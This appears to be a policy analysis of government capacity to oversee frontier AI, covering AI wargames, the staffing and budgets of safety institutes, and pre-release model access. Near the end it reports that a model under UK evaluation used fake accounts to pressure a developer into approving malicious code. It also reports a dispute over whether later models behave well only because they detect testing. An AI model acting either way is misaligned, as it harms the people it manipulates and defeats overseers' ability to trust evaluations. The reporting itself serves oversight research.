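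The dispute is easier to settle if the capacity a government starts with is separated from the capacity it builds later. The starting capacity is a fact, what the government tries to build is a choice, and how long the building takes is uncertain. The UK office could remain "policy off" and still describe the starting capacity and the possible delay. It could state, for instance, that the UK institute starts with its current staff and no legal right to access models, and that any new power takes between one and four years to work in practice. A department could then test its policy against both a one-year and a four-year delay.

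### Building capacity before deciding how strict to be

Winter and Bullock use the term "radical optionality" for a strategy in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. The argument has four premises:

- AI may bring a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or which rules would work best.
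- A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for it.

If these scenarios are right, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will start regulating too late, but detailed rules written now will probably be wrong. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions.

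Their proposals include reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, better hiring and stronger security against the theft of models. The strategy is "radical" because they would have governments spend almost without limit on it. They argue that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted is still worth its price if it has a 5 per cent chance of improving such an important transition. A fuller version of this test is that a measure is worthwhile when

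$$pB > C + qH$$

Here *p* is the chance that the measure helps, *B* is the benefit if it does, *C* is the cost, *q* is the chance that it backfires, and *H* is the harm if it does. Winter and Bullock think *B* is so large that *C* hardly matters, and they choose measures they expect to do little harm. But *H* could also be very large if a government used its new capacity to punish opponents or entrench itself. Because of this danger, they don't propose wider emergency powers. They also expect oversight by elected politicians to restrain regulators who might use new powers too eagerly.

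Winter and Bullock's cautious proposals would mostly help governments find out about AI and judge it. Few would help governments change what a developer does, which might require the United States to pass a new law at short notice. They note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, as part of an argument against hastily overriding state AI laws. At that rate, it is doubtful that Congress would grant new powers in time, even if officials were well informed. Winter and Bullock also mention rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. These would help, but lawmakers would have to choose the trigger in advance, which requires some of the prediction that the strategy is meant to avoid.

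Supporters of strict regulation could also object that the danger may arrive before governments have the capacity to deal with it. Winter and Bullock reply that these supporters should back capacity-building anyway, because it is politically more realistic than a ban and they can still ask for more. That seems right for reporting duties, which California, New York and the EU have already introduced in some form. The argument is less convincing for testing, since Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that bills to create a federal testing regime were not seen as having a serious chance of passing.

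The 2026 UK scenarios provide a test of the claim that the strategy works in many different futures. In Slow Burn, where AI progress slows, much of the preparation might be unnecessary, as Winter and Bullock accept for a plateau. In Open Frontier, Western reporting duties would probably miss many Chinese developers, and no regulator could recall a model that people had already downloaded. In Take-Off, skilled testers would be extremely valuable, but those in the UK would still receive the leading models months after the American government. The strategy therefore looks more useful for the United States than for a country that depends on American companies.

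Governments can also lose regulatory capacity. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report safety information to the Commerce Department, but the government abandoned the plan after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. None of the 2026 UK scenarios includes a government that builds up its capacity and a successor that dismantles it shortly before a crisis. A fair test of radical optionality would include this case.

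## How wargames and tabletop exercises represent government capacity

A scenario writer can leave open whether a company would obey a government's order, but when a player gives such an order in a wargame, the umpire (often called the facilitator in AI games) has to decide what happens before play can continue. Each ruling implies something about what the state can do, so a game of this kind represents government capacity even if its designers never thought of it as a variable.

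### How a turn works

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI. It grew out of an exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. Its four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. A turn runs roughly as follows, according to Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox's *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019):

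1. The facilitator describes the state of the world.
2. The teams negotiate with one another.
3. Each team chooses its actions, some public and some private.
4. The facilitator decides what each action achieves, sometimes with dice, and tells either everyone or only the teams concerned.

After the last turn, the facilitator reveals anything still hidden, and the players can dispute the rulings.

Designers begin to set the government's capacity before the first turn, when they choose the roles. In an eight-player version that Avin and colleagues describe, the American government consisted of the president and the secretary of defense. Nobody played a regulator or the head of a safety institute, so the facilitator had to imagine what such officials would notice and how well they would do their jobs. During play, the facilitator's account of the world determines what the government team knows.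 The number of actions allowed limits how much the team can attempt, and the rulings determine how much of it works. Capacity also affects negotiations, because a company has more reason to cooperate with a government that could force it to.

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise assigns each player an actor, such as the US government, the leading AI company or the AIs themselves. The facilitator, called "Reality", rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain, according to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. Deciding whether to roll is a judgement about government capacity, because an order to a company succeeds without a roll if the facilitator feels sure the company would obey.

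RAND, an American research organization, runs a series of exercises called Infinite Potential that needs fewer rulings. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which players act as members of a National Security Council committee that advises the president on an AI crisis. They discuss the crisis over two turns, using a scenario RAND writes in advance. The government's capacity appears mainly in this discussion, when players say what they would like to do and doubt that anyone could do it.

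### Who has played

The early, mostly unstructured versions of Intelligence Rising ran at more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) analyses 43 later games. The AI Futures Project reports that players of its exercise have included congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In RAND's newer Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of this scenario.

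| Exercise | Sessions | Players | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43, from September 2020 to July 2024 | Usually 8–12; 20–60 at conferences | About 4½ hours on average |
| AI Futures Project | More than 30 | 8–14 per session | 4 hours |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4, in 2025 | 11–14 per session, 50 in total | 2 hours |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in total | 2 hours |

These exercises are only some of those that people have played. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* mentions "hundreds of immersive simulations", most of which have no public record. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes a preview in Berkeley of The Endgame, a live game in which about 40 players play roles including AI companies, venture capitalists and the Chinese government.

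### Actions, information and odds

A designer can represent government capacity by setting how many actions the government team can take, what information it receives, or how likely its orders are to succeed.

Each team in Intelligence Rising gets two policy actions per turn, a limit that the designers introduced to make attention scarce. The United States holds a presidential election every two turns, so a turn represents two years, and auditing a frontier developer would use one of a superpower's two policy actions for that period. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players rarely prioritised audits, even though American companies often acted without their government's knowledge. The limit on actions may explain this as well as the players' judgement does. Governments and companies also get the same number of actions. They differ in their scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power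 and budget, but none of these scores measures whether officials can evaluate an AI model.

Teams in Intelligence Rising can keep their actions and research secret, so a government may learn about a dangerous project only through espionage or a tip from another team. A designer could represent a strong reporting duty by telling the government about a secret training run immediately, and a weak one by telling it two turns later.

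In the first turn of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. The players said an attack by China would be an act of war requiring an assertive response, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to contain it. They couldn't prepare to confront China around Taiwan while seeking its close cooperation, so they put great value on being able to identify the attacker quickly.

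In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator resolves actions with several six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 is a success, according to the player briefing *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. Each die therefore succeeds a third of the time. If an action needs only one success, rolling three dice gives it a chance of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent.

Facilitators can require more than one roll for an action. When the American team tries to nationalize an AI company, it may face one check for opposition in Congress and another for the company's legal challenge. If the team has a 70 per cent chance of passing each check, its chance of passing both is about 50 per cent. The odds can also depend on what players have built. In some games with an AI treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply, and cheating is harder if the players put more effort into verification.

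### A halt order with numbers

Suppose a government team orders a halt to large training runs, and one company continues in secret. The facilitator decides that the government has a 0.4 probability of learning about the violation and, if it does learn, a 0.5 probability of being able to enforce the order. The chance that the order binds the violator is

$$0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$$

In 100 such turns, the government would on average stop the company 20 times. In another 20 it would know about the violation but be unable to end it, and in the remaining 60 it would never find out. A game that leaves out one or both rolls gives a very different picture:

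| How the facilitator handles the order | Chance of stopping the violator |
|---|---|
| Every order succeeds | 100% |
| Roll for enforcement only | 50% |
| Roll for detection only | 40% |
| Roll for both | 20% |

Letting every order succeed makes the state five times as effective against violators as it should be. It also removes any reason to add inspectors or legal powers, and players may conclude that a government's only difficulty is deciding to act. With both rolls, raising the probability of detection from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the chance of stopping the company, as would raising the probability of enforcement from 0.5 to 1.

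The 20 per cent applies only to a company that violates the order. If the company has a 70 per cent chance of obeying voluntarily, the order works 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76 per cent of the time. A facilitator who lets routine orders succeed may therefore be making a reasonable simplification. But a company that expects to win the race by continuing is much less likely to obey, and such a company matters most in a game about an AI race. If two companies violate the halt and their rolls are independent, the government stops both only 4 per cent of the time.

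The facilitator must also decide what carries over to the next turn. If the company continues for three turns and the facilitator makes both rolls afresh each time, the government's chance of stopping it at some point is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. But enforcement may have failed because the government has no legal power to stop the company, and it will still lack that power on the next turn. If the facilitator instead rolls for detection each turn but for enforcement only once in the game, the chance falls to (1 − 0.6³) × 0.5, or 39 per cent.

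Events in the game can also change these probabilities. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026) reports on three sessions about a fictional model that criminals use for cyberattacks. In the first turn, the government has some leverage over the developer because it has backed and funded the company. The second turn introduces an equally capable rival model whose weights anyone can download, which removes that leverage. For the rival model, the 0.5 probability of enforcement in the worked example would fall almost to zero.

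### How governments fare in the games

Companies outpaced governments in most of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising. Government players tended to react to existing harms, and some were still working on misinformation while companies were trying to automate most jobs. Even governments that took strong action on AI safety early sometimes turned to other goals later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that states need technically informed views of their own, and they welcome safety institutes as a step towards this.

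However, the game was designed so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so governments fell behind partly because of the design. The players' behaviour is better evidence, since they could have acted early but mostly didn't. Since 2023, some games have included a "policy tree" based on newer research on governing frontier AI, which might help government teams find better options. The analysis excludes those games, so it can't show whether the tree helped.

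The AI Futures Project says that governments in its exercise are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. The original version begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The organizers chose this date partly because they think major government intervention is unlikely before someone automates AI research engineering. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a version that begins in January 2028, with each half-hour turn representing one to three months. Even eight turns would cover no more than two years. A government team has little time to recruit experts or pass laws, so the exercise mostly tests the capacity the government starts with.

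Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises identified weaknesses in all three parts of regulatory capacity. They wanted faster ways to trace an attack to its source. They also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. Many thought this would require help from AI companies because the talent works there. In every session they wanted to shut down infected machines and vulnerable infrastructure, but they doubted that the government could do so selectively. Some suggested building physical off switches into robots and other connected devices.

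### What games can show

Role-play has some record of predicting decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people were very bad at forecasting the outcome of a conflict when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups who acted out the roles and interacted did much better. But this is evidence about what people decide. Whether a company obeys an order depends on inspectors, courts and contracts that are absent from the exercise, so a game's result on that question can be no better than the facilitator's assumptions.

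The players may not resemble the officials they portray, either. Of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency exercises, 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts. The share with government experience ranged from all 11 players in one session to 1 of 12 in another. Players of Intelligence Rising were mostly in Europe and North America, and many already worked on AI or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

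The samples are also small. An event that happens in half of all possible sessions has a 1 in 16 chance of happening in four out of four. More sessions would reduce this problem but wouldn't correct an assumption that every session shares. Three people helped design Intelligence Rising, ran the 43 games and co-wrote the analysis. They filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the games and sometimes handled nationalization differently.

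In a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, someone who had played two AI games wished that the simulations could respond accurately to creative strategies instead of relying on a game master's hurried calls. Language models could make rulings faster, but Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that they can also make rulings opaque. A model that both plays the actors and umpires the game determines what each actor attempts and whether it works. Matlin argues that such games should not inform policy without an auditable case for their safety.

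RAND's organizers would reply that they are not trying to estimate probabilities. Smith and colleagues look for the judgements players struggle to make, the capabilities they wish they had, and the plans ("playbooks") that someone should write before a crisis. Girven, a co-author of the Viral Uplift report, describes preparedness as a discipline that people must practise in advance. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching tool, and its early players were encouraged to try some unlikely actions.

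A small number of sessions can be enough to find gaps in a government's plans. One session can reveal that nobody in the room knows who could order a data centre to disconnect, and running it a hundred times would add little. But a player's belief that a plan is missing still needs checking, because an agency that wasn't represented may already have one. A capability that players ask for may also turn out to be useless in the crisis they face.

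RAND may test the usefulness of such capabilities directly. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could let players analyse and attribute the cyberattack quickly. If some groups received this ability and similar groups did not, the organizers could compare their decisions. They would learn more about its value if the facilitator also recorded the odds behind each ruling, so that another team could replay the same crisis with different odds.

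## Technical staff, pay and budgets

Many players in RAND's exercises doubted that a government could analyse an unfamiliar model without AI companies' help. Its ability to do so depends on whom it has hired and what it can pay. Staff and budgets are input indicators, which measure what a government puts in. Published figures for them often describe different things, even though they look like the easiest part of regulatory capacity to count.

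### What the people and money are for

Suppose officials want to know whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. Biologists first have to decide which tasks would make a real difference to an attacker. Engineers turn those tasks into a test and build software, called scaffolding, that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. They try several versions of the scaffolding, because a model that fails with one may succeed with another. Finally, someone has to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it really solved the problem or the test was faulty.

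IFP, the Institute for Progress, is an American think tank that estimated the cost of this and related work for the US centre in spring 2026. It divided the work into four parts, with these annual costs:

- **Bringing frontier AI expertise into government:** $3.5 million
- **Developing tests and standards:** $24.6 million
- **Tracking AI progress and running the tests:** $13.7 million
- **Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry:** $10.2 million

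These add up to $52 million, which would pay for about 150 people at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, including overheads. Managers, support staff, contractors and computing bring the total to as much as $84 million. Computing adds only about 8 per cent to the cost of staff and overheads. IFP also priced a minimal centre at $26 million. Its staff could run basic tests but would have little time for industry or foreign partners.

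IFP expects the tests to last for many years, so the engineers who build them can move on to other work. That may be optimistic, because officials learn little from a test once every new model passes it.

A testing body can borrow some of its experts from government departments. IFP expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But testers who work with classified information need security clearance, which excludes some candidates and delays others.

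A body that enforces a law needs lawyers and inspectors as well as technical staff. The EU AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, from checking technical compliance to levying fines, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its headcount therefore isn't directly comparable with that of a safety institute, which mostly does research and testing.

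### Promised, appropriated and spent

An American budget figure may be a request from the president, an amount Congress has authorised, or an appropriation, which is money the agency can use. A British figure may be a minister's announcement covering several years. None of these figures shows what a body spent.

| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | £100 million announced | $10 million for 2024/25 | €46.5 million, moved from existing budgets; 27 technology specialists recruited |
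| 2025 | About 250 staff, about 90 of them technical (August) | $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026 | More than 125 staff (autumn) |
| 2026 | About $80 million a year; a further £120 million announced (October) | Up to $10 million appropriated; $28 million requested for 2027 | 36 staff in the unit with the new enforcement powers (July) |

The early budgets come from the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, written around September 2024, and the 2025 staff numbers come from Transformer.

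ABC News put the US centre's $10 million budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies about $80 million a year for the UK institute. The gap narrows a little if the US centre's loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology is included. The loan adds about $5 million a year, so IFP put the centre's working budget at $15 million.

Other parts of NIST, the centre's parent agency, also work on AI. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money, NIST received $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which the centre got $10 million. Someone scoring American testing capacity would need to know how much the other $45 million contributes to it.

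IFP's estimate of $84 million, which is close to the UK institute's budget, is a more useful guide to what the centre needs than a figure scaled to total government spending. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK on that basis, but testing a model doesn't cost more in a larger country.

The EU figure of 36 comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and covers only the AI Office unit that evaluates models. Comparing it with the UK institute's 250 staff would exaggerate the gap. The institute's 90 technical staff are a better comparison, although some of the 36 may not be technical. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the office's compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 people.

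In October 2026, four days before the annual Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the UK institute an additional £120 million without specifying the period. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted this to $161 million, and at that exchange rate the institute's existing budget is about £60 million a year. Spread over three years, the new money would raise the annual budget by about two-thirds, and over five years by about 40 per cent. A scenario writer who added the full £120 million to one year's budget would triple it.

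The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the UK institute. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. If a testing body accepted similar gifts, an exercise should record them separately from public money, since the companies could stop giving them.

Smaller governments had published much less by 2024. Canada had allocated 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, or 10 million a year. Singapore gave its safety institute's work to an existing Digital Trust Centre, which had received a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars in 2022, and it was unclear how much of that remained. The Centre for Future Generations couldn't determine Japan's funding and left South Korea out of its analysis because the government had announced few details. For these countries, a scenario value based on 2024 announcements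 should be labelled with that year, because the institutes may have grown or shrunk since.

### The US centre from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration established the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The institute recruited well at first. Within 74 days of announcing its leadership, it hired Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as head of AI safety.

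In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mandate more focused on national security and foreign AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan added many tasks the next month, but the Institute for Progress (IFP) points out that these are recommendations and aren't legally binding.

The centre then had three heads in four months. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman still held both jobs in November.

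Meanwhile, the centre published less. The administration had told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to June 2026 press reports summarized in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. However, NIST's website lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after those press reports appeared, so the halt may apply mainly to American models. Anyone using publications as an indicator should count assessments of domestic and foreign models separately, since a government may be willing to publish weaknesses in a rival's products.

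By November 2026 the centre had its third name, CAISSI. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that a closer connection to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be true, and a scenario that scores only the budget would record any extra money but miss any loss of independence.

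Congress may establish the centre in law, which would make it harder for a later administration to abolish. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to do this by Representative Jay Obernolte, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June. The bill would also change the centre's name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient. He proposed $100 million and the removal of a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments. The committee's chairman supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later.

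The administration had already asked for more than the bill would authorise. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, while cutting funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole by about 14 per cent. IFP gives the requested amount as $27 million. Either amount would be enough for IFP's minimal centre, but is only about a third of what IFP thinks the centre's full list of tasks would cost.

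### Why hiring succeeds or fails

The UK institute hired quickly because its founders exempted it from much of normal civil service practice. Ian Hogarth, its chair, compared it to "great startups within government". It can pay more than the civil service typically does and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, also strongly supported it. Within 81 days it had hired researchers with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier developers. Later recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

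The EU AI Office had a law to enforce and still hired more slowly. Transformer's interviews suggest several reasons:

- **Pay:** Job advertisements offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, and rigid pay scales left little room to offer more.
- **Nationality:** Staff must be EU citizens, and the office is under informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities.
- **Speed:** Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.
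- **Location:** Many European AI specialists prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels.

The office attracted some strong researchers to its safety unit, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND and Simon Möller from Google. But applications for its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. At least two of the office's staff moved to the UK institute that year.

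Pay can't explain the whole difference, since neither body can match the seven-figure packages that technical staff can earn at top AI companies. The UK institute probably attracts researchers partly by offering interesting work with few bureaucratic obstacles. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, suggested that it also helps that many of the UK institute's staff can concentrate on advanced models because they don't have to regulate anyone. If he is right, a UK law giving the institute enforcement powers might make it a less attractive employer, or at least require it to recruit a different kind of person.

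The US centre's pay falls somewhere between the two. IFP's cost model uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal scale in Washington, and NIST has special authority to pay senior researchers more. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also offers guest research arrangements, which let the centre use people who don't hold federal posts. In 2026, though, candidates would have had to consider the centre's repeated changes of leadership. A better salary may not persuade researchers to join a body whose next director might change its purpose or stop them from publishing.

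### Leaving the work to private bodies

Governments that can't hire enough experts could rely on experts employed by private bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify that developers meet a high standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from tort liability (being sued for damages) when customers misuse their models. Several private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

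Ball argues that a traditional regulator is unlikely to adapt well or quickly enough to AI, and that a single central regulator has both political and practical drawbacks. The EU AI Office's record supports the practical argument. A private body could offer market salaries, recruit from any country and fill a senior post in weeks. It would also survive a change of president more easily than the US centre's leadership did.

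But the government would still need experts to oversee the private bodies. If one body takes a month to test each model and refuses some certificates, while another takes two days and approves everything, developers will prefer the second unless officials can tell that its tests are worthless. Ball recognizes the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards, but officials can apply them only if they can judge the quality of a test. If officials repeated a third of the private tests, they might need far fewer testers, but they would need almost the same range of skills, because a bad certificate could concern biology, cybersecurity or anything else the private bodies cover.

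National security is another reason to keep some experts in government. IFP argues that the country needs a team with the access and skill to "produce answers the market won't", such as whether foreign models contain hidden backdoors. Some of that work relies on classified information. Ball's own safeguards for frontier AI include giving models to the government for national security tests before release, and someone in government would have to be able to run those tests. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), which isn't a direct reply to Ball, calls for rebuilding the government's expertise immediately.

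Governments already share some of this work with companies. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem through a partnership with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. IFP wants a much larger centre but accepts that outsiders can do much of the research on backdoors and that industry is already good at testing general capabilities.

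The disagreement is therefore mostly about how small the government's own team can be. Ball notes that only a few companies build frontier models, so the law can track them relatively easily "without a massive near-term boost in state capacity". This is a good reason to think private governance could start soon, but it also suggests that a fairly small public body could keep up with those companies. Scenario designers should probably give private bodies their own variable and separately rate the government's ability to check them.

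### Ratios that work across scenarios

A staff total says little unless readers know how much work there is. If a scenario gives the UK institute 180 technical staff in 2029, it might be twice as capable as in 2025 or hopelessly overstretched. Two ratios help: technical staff per frontier developer, and the staff time available for each major model release. The second can be written as

$$\text{staff-years per release} = \frac{T \times s}{R}$$

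where *T* is the number of technical staff, *s* is the share of their time that they spend testing new models, and *R* is the number of major releases a year.

Suppose an exercise lists six frontier developers, each with three major releases a year, and assumes testers spend half their time on new models. Then *R* is 18 and *s* is 0.5. IFP's estimates imply that the US centre could have at most about 43 staff, the number that $15 million would pay for if the centre spent nothing on computing or contractors.

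| Body | People counted | Per developer | Staff-years per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, August 2025 | 90 technical staff | 15 | 2.5 |
| EU evaluation unit, July 2026 | 36 staff of all kinds | 6 | 1.0 |
| US centre, fiscal year 2026 | At most about 43 staff of all kinds | 7 | 1.2 |

The EU and US values are high estimates because they count all staff as technical, though the US value leaves out guest researchers and people on loan from other agencies.

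Dividing by the same number of developers doesn't change how the three bodies compare, but the ratios become useful when the amount of work changes. Suppose that by 2029 there are eight developers, each with six major releases a year, and the UK institute has doubled its technical staff to 180. It then has 22.5 people per developer, 50% more than before, but only 180 × 0.5 / 48 = 1.9 staff-years per release, 25% less than before. Automated testing might make up the difference, so the exercise should also state how much work one tester can do.

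The two ratios can therefore move in opposite directions, so designers need to choose between them. Ball notes that developers now update their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to say what counts as a major release. Staff per developer avoids this problem and suits a regulator that supervises whole companies. Staff time per release works better for a scenario about whether testers can finish before a launch, if the exercise defines a major release in advance.

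Three other measures would show whether a body is likely to keep its staff. The first is its top advertised salary as a share of what a frontier developer pays. If the developer offers $1 million, the share is 12 per cent for the EU AI Office, before its tax advantage, and about 20 per cent for the US centre's standard scale. The second is how long senior posts stay empty. The post of lead scientific adviser in the EU was empty for at least nine months. The third is how many years ahead the government has promised funding. In 2024 the UK institute had a commitment until 2030, while the US centre depended on Congress for funding every year.

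## Government access to frontier models before release

In September 2026 the UK institute lost access to some of the newest American models, although its staff, budget and legal position hadn't changed. Exercises should therefore score access separately from staff and budget.

### Six parts of access

"The government has access" could mean that officials used one company's chatbot for an afternoon or examined every leading model for two months. Six questions distinguish between these cases.

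| Part | Question to score |
|---|---|
| Developers | What share of the listed frontier developers give access? |
| Time | How many days before release do testers get the model? |
| Depth | Do they get the ordinary interface, a version without safeguards, internal records or the weights? |
| Internal models | Do they also get models that the company uses but hasn't released? |
| Publication | Can they publish their results without the company's permission? |
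| Consequences | Can a bad result delay the release? |

What a test can reveal depends on the testers' level of access to the model. Testers using the ordinary interface see what a customer would see. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, they learn that its safeguards worked on that request, but not whether it could have carried out the attack. They can find that out by testing a version without safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards.

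Internal records, such as training data and the company's own test results, can show whether a model was trained on a test's questions. Testers who have the weights can run the model on their own computers, retrain it to look for hidden abilities and study its inner workings. But a government copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, said in October that AI companies couldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

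Testers who work inside the company could get much of this depth without moving the weights. In an exchange with MPs in November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, suggested that independent experts might work this way (transcribed in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

A disagreement about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows why the depth of access matters. During an evaluation by the UK institute, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they could tell they were being tested. Both explanations predict the same good behaviour, so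 more tests through the ordinary interface may not settle the question. Testers would have a better chance of settling it if they could study the models' inner workings or compare their behaviour in tests with logs of ordinary use.

### From promises to written agreements

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test their next models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary, and no law required a company to hand over a particular model or meet a particular deadline.

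In August 2024 the US centre announced written research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their models, while the UK institute relied mainly on goodwill for its access. Later that year the two bodies ran their first joint tests, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. They tested the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development before release, and published their findings afterwards.

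The centre later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. They are closer to contracts than the Bletchley promises were, but signing is still voluntary, and NIST mentions no penalty for a company that stops cooperating.

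The latest American arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its commitments are voluntary. In Basu's summary, the companies are to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

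### How the UK lost access and regained it

In early September 2026 Anthropic didn't give the UK institute its new Mythos 5.1 model. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The decision raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

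On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes press reports that the UK AI Security Institute wasn't going to get these models either. The White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

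By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed its decision, after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

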